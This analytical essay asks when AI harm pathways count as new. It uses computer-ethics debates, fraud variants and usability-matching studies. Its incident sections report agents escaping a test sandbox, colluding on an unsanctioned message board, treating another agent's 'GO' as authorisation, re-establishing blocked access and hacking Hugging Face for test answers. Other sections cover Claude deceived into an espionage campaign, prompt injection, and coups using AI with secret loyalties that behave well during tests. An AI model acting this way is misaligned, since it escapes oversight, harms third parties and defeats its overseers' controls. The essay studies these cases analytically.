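Moor describes a bank programmer who noticed that interest calculations leave fractions of a cent after rounding, and had the computer pay them into his own account. Moor calls this "an ordinary case of stealing", but still considers it relevant to computer ethics because the theft depends on the computer and the bank needs a policy for detecting it. An auditor without access to the program or sophisticated accounting software could easily miss the theft. People can therefore lack a rule for handling even an old kind of wrong.

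One possible test, based on the same idea, is that an AI harm pathway is new if it leaves people without a workable policy. The flood of automated complaints to a public office was too predictable to pass the non-obviousness test, but it might pass this one. If the office uses the number of complaints to judge how worried the public is, it now has to decide what counts as a complaint, and its existing rules may not cover that.

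However, a policy vacuum lasts only until somebody fills it. Maner objects that anyone who studies such vacuums has a subject that keeps changing, and that some practical problems arise because existing policies conflict, so adding another doesn't help. A vacuum can also result from neglect. If a government ignored a simple AI fraud for ten years, the missing rule would be better evidence of the government's inaction than of anything new about the fraud.

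### New species of familiar problems

Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999), compares ethical problems to living things. Computers produce new species of problem, but these belong to familiar genera such as privacy, harm, responsibility and putting people at risk. People had argued about property for centuries before software, but never about owning a sequence of ones and zeros that others could copy without taking it from its holder.

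Her best argument is a thought experiment. Suppose creatures from outer space arrive who look and talk much like us but sometimes behave strangely. We could call their strange behaviour immoral only if it broke a norm we already had, such as the norm against killing or lying. Similarly, people would recognise a computer problem as an ethical problem only if it threatened something they already value. So any harm that a person can recognise as a harm will belong to some old category.

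Jason (1990), in *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics*, goes further and denies that computer ethics exists as a subject. He distinguishes what philosophers study directly from what merely prompts them to study it. A car crash can prompt somebody to think about the problem of evil, but so can a plane crash, and nobody concludes that there should be a philosophy of automobiles. In his words, "Dispensability is the mark of indirectness". Computers threaten privacy, but so do hidden microphones, cameras and fingerprint files. If faulty software gives a cancer patient too much radiation, people may disagree about whether to blame the hospital, the software company or the programmer. They would disagree in the same way about the owner, dealer and manufacturer of a parked car that rolled over a bystander when its defective emergency brake gave way.

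Jason's comparison with the brake is good and probably applies to many accidents with AI products. But his conclusion is about what deserves a moral theorist's attention. He says that the questions about faulty software are important legal ones, and that "not everything of great social importance is of great philosophic importance". His list of inventions that changed society includes nuclear weapons. A missile and a stone raise the same question about when killing is justified, but people planning a city's defences have to treat them differently.

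The thought experiment has a similar limit. It shows only that the harm must be familiar, and the harm is one of six parts of a pathway. The actor, means, steps, bottleneck and target could all be new, and people could still see just as easily that somebody had been robbed.

#### Where the old categories run out

Johnson does not think that traditional norms can always resolve new cases. To assume so, she writes, is to presume "that there is never anything new". The privacy people expect from email, for example, depends on whether they think of it as a postcard, a letter or a telephone call, and nothing about email settles which comparison is right. Cookies, the small files that websites place on visitors' computers, are harder still. They resemble a shop assistant asking for a postcode, except that the customer can't refuse, and also a camera that watches everyone who enters the shop, though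 the website can't see who the visitor is.

She also distinguishes possibilities that computers create from those they only enhance. Before computers, nobody could disrupt thousands of lives by launching a virus from a keyboard, whereas the internet only made it easier, quicker and cheaper to reach colleagues abroad. By this standard, a cloned voice only enhances the director fraud, which good mimics could already commit, but AI creates the possibility of slopsquatting, which depends on a model inventing package names.

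This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't specify how different a new species must be to need separate treatment. Floridi and Sanders (2002) make this complaint about Johnson's species metaphor in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*. A new species might differ so much from its ancestors that it requires its own approach, or so little that theorists can ignore the change, and the metaphor fits both cases.

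### Looking for an analogue

Maner, in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1999), a revision of a 1996 paper, provides something closer to a test. An ethical problem is unique to computing if it meets three conditions:

1. Computer technology is its primary and essential feature.
2. It exploits some unique property of that technology.
3. It would not have arisen without the technology.

He allows a weaker version of the third condition, under which the problem would have arisen, but not in its present, highly altered form.

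To show that the computer is essential, Maner argues that there is no "satisfactory" analogue. Such an analogue would have to involve a machine that isn't a computer, and people would have to be able to transfer their moral intuitions readily from that case to the new one. Resemblance isn't enough, because two cases can look alike and still lead people to different judgments.

Maner's first example is a hospital computer system in Washington that stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 in a space that could not hold a number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the whole system collapsed. A car's odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but the engine and brakes keep working. Maner rejects the comparison because he wants a machine in which one small failure stops everything.

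Such machines do exist, though. A blown main fuse can black out a building, and most people would say that a hospital should not let its patients' care depend on one fuse. That intuition seems to apply well to the calendar too.

Maner's version of the rounding theft has a similar weakness. A programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and makes $6,000 in a year. Maner thinks this may be a new kind of stealing, since each transfer costs almost nothing, the scheme runs by itself and no victim loses enough to worry about. But a grocer who adjusts the shop's scales to read a few grams too high also profits from losses too small to notice, and the scales need no further attention. People have long regarded that as cheating. The bank programmer can rob far more people, which is a difference of scale.

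Copying software is Maner's best example. The thief gets a perfect copy and the owner keeps the original, so Maner thinks it is a mistake to equate copying with shoplifting. He rejects the analogy with photocopying because photocopies get worse with each generation. Jason had already suggested videotapes, which also let people copy a work without taking it from its owner. Tapes deteriorate too, but it's not obvious why a slightly blurred copy should be morally different from a sharp one.

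Floridi and Sanders conclude that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique. They would find it very surprising if a significant moral issue belonged to computing alone, since no moral issue in medicine or business is confined to that field. Maner concedes that after twenty years the field of computer ethics had not assembled "a critical mass of self-defining core issues". This is some evidence for Johnson's side, because a technology that regularly created new kinds of problem should have produced more undisputed examples by then.

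A failed search for an analogue is also generally weak evidence that a pathway is new, because the searcher may just not have thought of one, such as the fuse or the grocer. Calling a pathway new because it is absent from one reference set has the same weakness.

#### What the two sides dispute

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unique". *Foundational issues in information ethics* notes that people who call computer ethics unique mean different things by it. One possible meaning is that some acts involving computers have ethical qualities no other acts have. That claim looks hopeless, since copying software, for example, is right or wrong in the same way as other acts.

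Maner's conditions require that a problem depend on the technology, not that it have a new ethical quality, so a problem can meet them and still fall under an old moral category. Software copying can therefore be both a property dispute, as Johnson says, and a dispute that would not exist in this form without computers, as Maner says.

According to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, the philosopher Herman Tavani points out that it is a fallacy to infer unique ethical issues from a technology's unique features. The mistake is tempting with AI as well. Language models are the first machines to write convincing letters on any subject, but it doesn't follow that a swindler who sends such a letter has done a new kind of wrong.

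### What the general description loses

Either side can win the argument by choosing how abstractly to describe the harm. A traditionalist can call slopsquatting "deception", which is older than writing, and someone who wants to call it new can add detail until nothing earlier matches. Floridi and Sanders call the second strategy "safe but uninteresting" because no evidence could refute it, but no evidence could refute the first strategy either.

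Under a fairer rule, anyone who calls an AI harm old has to state the general description that covers both it and the earlier harm. Anyone who calls it new then has to name a decision that someone relying on that description would get wrong or couldn't make.

This proposed rule draws on the debate, but none of the participants states it. It builds on Maner's requirement that intuitions should transfer, but applies it to decisions, which are easier to check than intuitions. The table applies the rule to three cases.

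| Case | Old description | A decision the description supports | A decision it gets wrong or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding theft | Stealing from a bank's customers | Whether to prosecute the programmer | How to find losses that no customer will report |
| Software copying | Taking someone's property | Whether the owner has a complaint | How to compensate an owner who still has the original |
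| Slopsquatting | Planting malicious code under a deceptive package name | Whether to allow only approved packages | Which names to warn developers about |

In each case the old description is accurate, but someone needs more information than it provides. A judge can treat the rounding theft simply as stealing, but an auditor who knows only that it is stealing might wait for customers to complain.

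The rule overlaps with the test based on existing defences, but it also covers other decisions, such as whom to hold liable and which law applies. It resembles the proportionality rule as well, but it is based on factors that affect a person's response to the harm rather than factors that affect the harm itself.

Traditionalists can correctly object that almost any technical change affects some decision. For example, a new brand of voice-cloning software might change which company the police write to. The decision therefore has to matter to the people who use the list. A bank's fraud team would ignore the brand, but it might matter to an investigator who wants the maker's customer records.

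If an old description of a harm leaves out something important, an analyst should also look for another old description that includes it. For example, describing the flood of complaints as "too much post" suggests hiring more clerks, which would not show what the public thinks. "A petition with forged signatures" is just as old a description but much more useful, because it suggests checking whether the senders exist. If that check works, the office can take its policy from the old case. But the comparison fails if the complaints come from real people who each asked an AI system to write fifty letters, and the office might then do better to count people instead of letters.

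Old cases are worth this effort because people have experience with them. Johnson defends the traditional approach partly because people already know a lot about property and about which conversations should stay private. The history of software suggests that Maner goes too far in arguing that, without an effective analogue, people have to discover new moral values and formulate new principles. According to Johnson, lawyers and judges extended existing property law to software, with great difficulty, and in doing so partly decided what software was.

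### Aggravated, transformed or created

Lists of AI harms often settle whether a harm is new with a label, such as Microsoft's "novel" and "existing" or OpenAI's "qualitatively new". Maner used a similar scheme decades earlier in his original definition of computer ethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as the study of problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology".

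Each of his three labels has a plausible criterion. A computer aggravates a problem if it makes an existing harm worse, transforms it if people have to ask a different question about it, and creates it if the problem could not otherwise exist. But the examples in the debate show how easily people can dispute which label applies.

- **Aggravated.** Shops could always keep records of their sales, so Johnson says that computers enhanced this ability. She also calls buying something from a computerised shop "a very different act", because the purchase leaves a lasting record that others can combine into a profile of the customer. That sounds more like a transformation.
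- **Transformed.** Maner says that cheap encryption changed the privacy debate, because people who had worried about losing privacy began to worry about how much of it criminals had. But criminals could write in cipher long before computers, so one could say that encryption only aggravated an old problem for the police.
- **Created.** The hospital's calendar failure could not have happened without a computer, but it looks much less original beside the blown fuse.

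By 1999 Maner no longer thought that problems that computers merely aggravated deserved special status. That may be reasonable for defining an academic subject, but it would be a bad policy for a list of AI harms, because a harm that AI has made a hundred times more common may need attention sooner than one it has created.

A bare label can also mislead the people who rely on it. Labelling prompt injection "existing" would encourage developers to reuse the defences against SQL injection, while labelling it "novel" might lead them to overlook older advice that still applies. A short note on what is old and what has changed would help them more than either label.

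## A changed actor, target, bottleneck or step order: where the tests disagree

The seven answers are easiest to compare on the same cases. The variants of the director fraud in the first section each change one part of a known route. In that route, a human impersonator phones a clerk, claims to be the director, asks for a payment and then supplies the account details. The firm's defence is to call the director back.

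Depending on the test, none, some or all of the four variants are new. The table assumes that the known route is the only earlier description, that the harm is one firm losing one payment, and that "without AI" means with the tools of 2021. A question mark marks an arguable verdict, and the brackets in the last column show how much the count could change if the arguable verdicts were reversed.

| Is it new if... | Actor: an AI agent makes the call | Target: an AI payment agent gets the request | Bottleneck: a cloned voice replaces the mimic | Order: the account details come first | New pathways |
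|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no single earlier description contains it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| a skilled analyst would not have derived it? | No | No? | No | No | 0 (0 to 1) |
| it needs its own taxonomy entry? | No? | Yes | No | No | 1 (1 to 2) |
| existing defences do not stop it? | No | Yes? | No | No | 1 (0 to 1) |
| the harm was out of reach without AI? | No? | No | No? | No | 0 (0 to 2) |
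| its causal structure is different? | No? | No? | No? | Yes? | 1 (0 to 4) |
| it is a new kind of harm? | No | No | No | No | 0 |

In the top row, the known route anticipates none of the variants. It has a human caller, a human clerk, a natural voice and account details that arrive last. Each variant changes one of these, and none of the changes is inherent in the known route. A larger reference set could reverse any of these verdicts. In the bottom row, every variant is a way of getting money by deception, which is an old kind of harm.

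Tests can find the same number of new pathways and still disagree about which ones are new. The taxonomy, defence and causal tests each find one, but the first two count the changed target as new, while the causal test counts the changed order.

### A changed actor

An AI agent that phones the clerk automates a manual task and gets the same result, so a skilled analyst would find the change obvious. Calling the director back still stops the fraud because the director will deny having asked for the money.

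The taxonomy verdict is arguable. The objective, action and countermeasures are the same, which favours using the existing entry. But Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK had no entry for an agent running a whole attack, and a fraud that an agent plans and carries out alone might need its own entry.

Human fraudsters could steal the same payment, so the harm was possible without AI. This is arguable too, because OpenAI's criterion allows the description of an outcome to include who causes it. "An AI agent with no operator steals a payment" could not happen without AI, even though the firm loses no more than before.

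The causal structure looks the same because every step from the call onwards is unchanged, but the variant doesn't specify why the agent is calling. If a fraudster deployed it, the pathway still begins with a person's decision to steal. If a company told the agent to collect overdue debts and it resorted to impersonation on its own, nobody decided to steal. Two recent cyberattacks differ in much the same way.

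#### An espionage campaign that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations in several countries and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the key steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of what data to take. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

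Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but a first incident can still follow an old pathway. Much of Anthropic's evidence suggests this one did. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard, openly available tools, and the software it wrote itself "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

Outside experts disagreed about what was new. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University says that state-backed groups have used automation for years and that parts of the story are probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen sees "a hybrid model" in which the AI worked under human direction, and thinks existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes,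 who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thinks the attacks themselves were trivial but that the AI's role in largely directing the sequence was new.

Anthropic infers Claude's autonomy partly from its speed, which reached several operations per second. This speed shows that nobody was typing each command, but a script can work just as quickly without deciding anything. Anthropic's account of Claude choosing its next steps from what it had found is better evidence of autonomy. Anthropic's report also gives some support to Mitrokotsa's doubts, since Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results.

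The percentage of work Claude did is a poor guide to who was in control. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person accounted for only about 1% to 14% of the time, but the attack waited for their approval.

#### A break-in that nobody ordered

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, nobody gave that approval. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, when its agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face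 incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | People | The agents |
| Who approved the key steps | People | Nobody, though agents sometimes approved each other's plans |
| What the attack was for | Stealing intelligence | Finding answers to a test |
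| What the people in charge wanted | The break-ins | A measurement of the models' skill |

The agents had something like an approval step. One paused because the task didn't cover attacking an outside company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. In the espionage campaign, approval came from people who wanted the attack and could have stopped it.

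Some sources also described this incident as new. OpenAI (2026) called it "unprecedented", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. But Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls what the agents did at Hugging Face "a classic attack pattern". Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, thinks the escape looks less like an AI breakthrough than the result of a tool being less secure than people had thought.

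Both sceptics may well be right about the methods, but the break-in began differently from an ordinary attack. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to pass the test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. If the agents had been able to stop when a task seemed impossible, they might have had no reason to go to Hugging Face.

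That pattern doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and OpenAI names other causes, including training that had rewarded complex cheating. It still suggests that the case for calling the break-in causally new is stronger than the case for the espionage campaign. The campaign would not have happened without somebody's decision to spy, but the Hugging Face break-in involved no decision to attack that anyone could have reversed or punished.

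### A changed target

Criminals approach whoever can release a firm's money, so a skilled analyst would expect them to approach AI payment agents once firms start using such agents. That conclusion is arguable, because the analyst could predict the target more easily than what would persuade it. The firm could lose the same payment through a clerk, so the harm is possible without AI.

A taxonomy's editors have good reason to add an entry because the attack requires a component that the known route lacks. Defenders also have to monitor the agent's records and limit its payments, instead of training a clerk.

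The defence test is harder to apply because its result depends on how the analyst describes the existing defence. If the firm only instructs the agent to call the director, a persuasive caller might talk it out of doing so. A software lock that releases no money until the director confirms would be more reliable. The cheapest sufficient measure is therefore probably a habit for the clerk and a software lock for the agent, which makes the second version new. But an analyst who describes the existing defence as "the director confirms every payment" will conclude that it stops both versions.

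If only the target changes, the fraudster still calls, asks for money, supplies an account and gets paid, so the causal structure is the same. This is arguable because a real payment agent might accept requests by email, and then the fraudster wouldn't need a telephone or the director's voice.

#### When an AI decision-maker changes the route

One test is whether the words that fooled the agent would also have fooled a competent clerk. If so, replacing the clerk with an agent has probably not changed how the deception works. In the espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this "social engineering", the usual term for deceiving people into helping with an attack. The attackers also divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless, much as a criminal might hire several contractors and tell none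 of them the whole plan. Claude was a deceived accomplice rather than the victim, but a human accomplice could have fallen for the same story.

Technical weaknesses in agents are often familiar too. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that many "are not fundamentally novel" and belong to classes long known in earlier computer systems. Prompt injection is an exception under the clerk test, because a recruiter who found a hidden line in a CV saying "approve this candidate" would be unlikely to obey it.

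Replacing a person with an agent can also change what happens after a failed attempt. A clerk who gets a few strange calls will warn colleagues, but an agent that starts each conversation afresh may not. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success. A fraudster who gets three attempts before the clerk raises the alarm has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>). If the agent raises no alarm and the fraudster makes 200 attempts, the chance is about 98% (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>).

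The known route included an unwritten step in which failed calls put the clerk on guard. Replacing the clerk with software removes that step, so the two routes differ causally even if the fraudster says the same thing every time. A firm could restore the step by making the software block payment requests after three failures, as banks do with wrong PINs.

### A changed bottleneck

A skilled analyst who knows that good impersonators are scarce would find the use of a cloned voice obvious. The attack fits existing ATT&CK entries, and calling the director back stops it.

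Whether the harm was out of reach without AI depends on how the fraudster is described. A gifted mimic could have stolen the payment in 2021, so the harm was within reach if the description is only "a fraudster". It was out of reach for a fraudster who couldn't imitate the director or afford to hire someone who could.

The result of the causal test depends on how the analyst draws the preparation step. Mimicry and voice cloning both start with learning how the director sounds, and the later steps are the same. An analyst who draws that shared step in both diagrams would see one route, but one who draws "practise the voice" in one diagram and "obtain a recording" in the other would see two.

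#### Coups with fewer people

Removing a bottleneck matters much more when the scarce resource is other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally requires help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse or raise the alarm. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their cooperation.

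Needing many people acts as a defence against a plot because any of them might stop it. Suppose that a plot needs *n* people and each independently has a 5% chance of stopping it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.6% for 100 people and about 77% for five. The figures are invented, and real people aren't independent, since a soldier is more likely to refuse after seeing others refuse. But the chance of success rises steeply as the number of people falls.

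Most of the tests treat the AI-enabled coup differently from the cloned voice. It is new under the defence test because soldiers' refusal to take part can stop an ordinary coup but not one that doesn't need soldiers. It is new under the causal test because the plotter no longer needs people's cooperation, which an ordinary plotter might fail to get. It would also need its own taxonomy entry, because the countermeasures include checking AI systems for secret loyalties. Without AI, a coup was out of reach for a politician with no support in the army, but not for a general with enough loyal troops.

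A skilled analyst might still find the idea obvious, because once machines can do a soldier's work, it is easy to ask whose orders they will follow.

The two cases differ in how much protection depended on the bottleneck. The shortage of good mimics limited the number of frauds, but the firm had a separate defence that still works against a clone. In a coup, the need for cooperation is one of the main defences, so removing the bottleneck removes that defence. An analyst who sees AI remove a bottleneck should therefore check whether anyone was relying on it for protection.

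The argument about coups assumes AI systems that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, so its weight depends on how likely such systems are. If a coup still needed a few thousand people to maintain the machines, guard buildings and run the ministries, most of the old defence against coups would remain.

### A changed order

In the order variant, the fraudster plants false account details and then poses as the director to ask for the payment. A skilled analyst would find this obvious because the only change is that one step comes earlier. ATT&CK does not record the order of steps, so the variant needs no new entry. The director will still deny making the request. The variant doesn't involve AI, so the harm was possible without it.

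Only the anticipation test and the causal test count this variant as new. The causal test does so because a formal comparison of the two orders gives different graphs. That verdict is arguable, since the proportionality rule would ignore a reordering that doesn't affect the other steps.

#### When reordering defeats a check

Reordering matters when it lets the attacker change something before a check relies on it. Suppose the firm has two possible checks. The clerk can call the director back or pay only into accounts already in the firm's records. The fraudster can plant account details in those records, then either request a payment or wait for a genuine invoice from a supplier.

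| Check | Details follow a false request | Details planted, then a false request | Details planted, then a genuine invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the director back | Stops it | Stops it | Fails |
| Pay only accounts on record | Stops it | Fails | Fails |

The records check fails in both planted versions because the false account is already on record when the clerk looks. The call fails only against the genuine invoice, because the director did approve that payment. The same reordering therefore matters in three of the four combinations of version and check. The firm could stop both planted versions by confirming every change to the account details with a call to the supplier on a number it already had.

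The Hugging Face incident contains a real example of a changed step order. An agent is supposed to solve an ExploitGym task by exploiting a flaw, which then reveals the answer. According to OpenAI, most agents had already worked out the answer from public code. They went on to look for the intended route to it because the published version of the test also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version checked only the answer, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Reversing the order could have passed OpenAI's check but might have failed the published one.

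Davidson and colleagues describe a more dangerous reordering, in which somebody could build a secret loyalty into military AI systems before the army tests them. The systems could pass the tests and act on that loyalty only after deployment. Human plotters can also wait until they have passed their security checks, so the order alone is not new. But the army could repeat its tests every month and still find nothing if the systems behaved well during every test.

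### Questions that more detail would not settle

More detailed descriptions would settle many of the arguable verdicts. For example, if the description of the first variant included the agent's reason for calling, analysts could agree on whether its causal structure had changed. Other disagreements would remain because analysts use the tests to answer different questions.

#### What the list is for

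Hugging Face and OpenAI needed to respond differently to the same break-in. Before Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, it closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). These steps would all have made sense against human intruders.

Its one unusual recommendation was for defenders to keep a capable AI model on their own computers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, they were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.

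OpenAI's list of measures is much less familiar. It includes training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Changing a human burglar's instructions would not have a comparable effect.

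A company that runs websites could therefore file the break-in under known intrusions, while an AI developer would need a new entry. Evidence of what each user of the list would do differently with the new entry can show whether it is useful to that user, but not which user the list should serve. The list's maintainers have to decide that before they choose a test.

#### Which date and whose knowledge

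The tests also use different baselines. Anticipation depends on what people had published by a certain date, and non-obviousness depends on what a skilled analyst would have derived from those publications. "Net new" depends on what people could do with older tools, and the defence test depends on the measures available now.

Whether the espionage campaign counts as new could depend on a few months' difference in the cut-off date. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had developed a similar framework earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. If the reference set includes their work, the general idea of an AI system running most stages of an attack was already known when Anthropic detected the campaign in September. A cut-off at the end of 2024 would exclude their work. The more specific description, with spies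 and real targets, could be new under either cut-off.

The verdict on novelty can also change as analysts learn more about an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model was behind it. The company wrote about an attacker and reported the break-in to the police. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during a test. The break-in had first looked like an attack with an unusual tool, but now it looked like an attack that nobody had ordered. Analysts who give an early verdict should therefore state what they knew at the time.

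Dated documents can usually show what people had published, but establishing what they could have done is harder because somebody has to try it with the older tools. To test Mitrokotsa's claim about existing scripts, for instance, researchers could give two equally skilled teams the same practice network, let only one use an AI agent, and compare how far each gets and how long it takes. Without such a comparison, her claim and Anthropic's are both informed opinions about a baseline nobody has measured.

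#### Whether a whole can be new when its parts are not

Wilkes and Willison could both be right, because Wilkes is describing how the steps are combined and Willison is describing the steps themselves. The combination can count as new under the anticipation test, but a catalogue of single steps has nowhere to record it. The non-obviousness test depends on whether a skilled analyst had a reason to combine the steps.

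The relevant question is whether the whole can do something its parts can't. At Hugging Face, agents with separate tasks pooled their discoveries and computing power. OpenAI believes this made them far more capable than any one agent might have been alone. The best test would be to rerun the evaluation with and without a shared channel. OpenAI's staff cleared the agents' message board in early July while repairing the system it was on, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July, so we can tell little from this about what they would have done without it.

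That episode does provide evidence that the agents could replace a blocked step, which is a different property of the whole and one that a list of the individual steps would not show. OpenAI had also blocked one of the routes the agents were using, and within days they had regained internet access by another. Breaking one link in a fixed sequence stops the whole attack, but if the attacker can replace that link, the defender has to block every alternative or detect the attempt.

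An agent that finds another way in when the first one fails is a different kind of attacker from a script that repeats fixed commands. But human intruders also do this, so the agent may only be a cheaper version of a persistent human team. Analysts who disagree about whether the pathway as a whole is new may therefore be comparing it with different earlier attackers.

#### Whether scale alone can change the kind

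A larger scale can make a harm "net new", but a predictable increase in scale does not make a pathway non-obvious. Anyone who thinks AI produces only new versions of old harms will say that a million thefts are the same kind of harm as one theft.

More attempts can make a previously unsuccessful attack succeed, even if its steps stay the same. Suppose an attack has five stages and each attempt at a stage has a 50% chance of working. An intruder who gets one attempt at each stage has about a 3% chance of completing the attack (0.5<sup>5</sup>). With five independent attempts at each stage, the chance of passing a stage rises to about 97%, and the chance of completing the attack rises to about 85%. Defenders can then no longer rely on most intruders giving up.

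The best evidence that scale has changed the kind of pathway, at least for a defender, is that a response that worked at the old volume no longer works. Investigators at Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, and they used AI systems to do in hours what would usually have taken days. The volume changed how they investigated, but the repairs Hugging Face describes were ordinary.

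The director fraud has a clearer limit. If each callback takes three minutes and the director can spare an hour a day, the check can handle 20 requests a day. An AI agent that makes 200 calls a day would exceed that limit, and the clerk would have to delay genuine payments or make some without checking. For that firm, the agent's calls are a new pathway under the defence test, even though each call is the old fraud. A firm that receives five such calls a day can keep calling the director back.

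## Whether people applying a test reach the same verdict

Two analysts can apply the same test to the same pathway and reach different verdicts. Researchers have measured such disagreement in related tasks, such as deciding whether two reports describe the same software problem, which category an attack belongs to, or whether a research proposal copies earlier work. Their results suggest that analysts would usually agree on broad categories but often disagree about whether two detailed descriptions match. An analyst who misses an earlier description of the pathway will also call it new, whichever test they use.

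None of the studies below asked people to sort AI harm pathways into "same" and "different", so the figures are only a rough guide to how well people would do it.

### Matching reports of the same problem

The closest research comes from usability testing, in which evaluators look for the problems people have when using a product. Several evaluators often test the same product, and someone then has to decide which of their reports describe the same problem. The editor of a list of harm pathways has much the same task.

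Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, describes the measure researchers most often use, called any-two agreement. It is the number of problems that two evaluators both found, divided by the number of distinct problems they found between them. The result depends heavily on whoever does the matching. Suppose two evaluators each list seven problems:

| Pairs that the matcher treats as the same problem | Distinct problems | Any-two agreement |
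|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 17% |
| 4 | 10 | 40% |
| 6 | 8 | 75% |

The evaluators' lists are identical in every row. A stricter matcher reports more problems and less agreement.

Sauro collected 33 results on agreement between evaluators, ranging from 4% to 75% with a median of 27%. When evaluators had watched the same people use the product, the median was 59%. But only one study defined when two statements described the same problem. A low figure could therefore mean that the evaluators noticed different problems, or that whoever compared their reports failed to recognise the same problem in different words. In *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* (1997), Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson warned that existing ways of matching predicted problems to observed ones lacked rigour or generality.

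#### Four ways to match

Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, tested how much the matching technique matters. They had 52 novice evaluators match the same set of descriptions, which came from three studies in which users thought aloud as they worked. The evaluators used four techniques:

- comparing the solutions to the problems
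- grouping the problems to help the application's owner set priorities
- applying a model that Lavery and colleagues had proposed
- classifying each problem with the User Action Framework, a decision tree for usability problems.

The first technique resembles the test based on existing defences, and the last resembles the taxonomy test.

The techniques produced different numbers of groups and of unique problems. They also led people to match different descriptions, so some techniques differed in more than strictness. The evaluators said they paid attention to different things depending on the technique. Hornbæk and Frøkjær warn that these differences could make findings in usability research less reliable, since most comparisons of evaluation methods depend on matching.

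In a companion study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and match the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. Sauro reports 41% for the experts' matching and 47% for the teams'.

Those percentages are similar, but the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. In the table above, two matchers who each found four pairs would both report 40% agreement, even if they had no pair in common. Two teams that each found forty new AI harms could likewise have found different harms.

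Hornbæk and Frøkjær propose treating matching as a way of making sense of problems, without assuming that a correct answer exists. That suits a list with no particular purpose, but if the list is for defenders, they can settle some disputes by trying the same defence against both pathways.

The percentages probably don't transfer to threat analysis, because most of the participants were novices and a usability problem is usually simpler than a harm pathway. The effect of the matching technique is more likely to transfer, because the tests for harm pathways also differ in what they direct attention to.

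#### Matching in pairs

One remedy is to have analysts match pathways together, though two small studies suggest that working together makes people merge more. In *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, Hvannberg and Law had eight students extract 71 problems from recordings and transcripts, remove duplicates alone, and return a week later to merge problems in pairs. The odds of keeping a problem separate instead of merging it were about five to one when students worked alone and one to three in pairs.

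Some of that change may be due to the task. Two people who have studied the same recordings will have duplicates between their lists as well as within them, so they have more to merge. But *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008), an earlier study of ten novices, attributes excessive merging partly to persuasion. Its participants gave in to each other when they negotiated and merged problems too leniently, which also inflated the severity ratings.

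In Hvannberg and Law's study, confidence rose for 56% of the problems that pairs merged. It is therefore risky to treat a committee's confidence as evidence that its matches are right. For severe harms, analysts could record their verdicts separately before discussing them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Any-two agreement ignores the pairs that both people consider different. Studies of classification usually count all the judgments and then correct for agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two analysts compare the same 100 pairs of pathways:

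| | Second analyst: same | Second analyst: different |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: same | 5 | 5 |
| First analyst: different | 5 | 85 |

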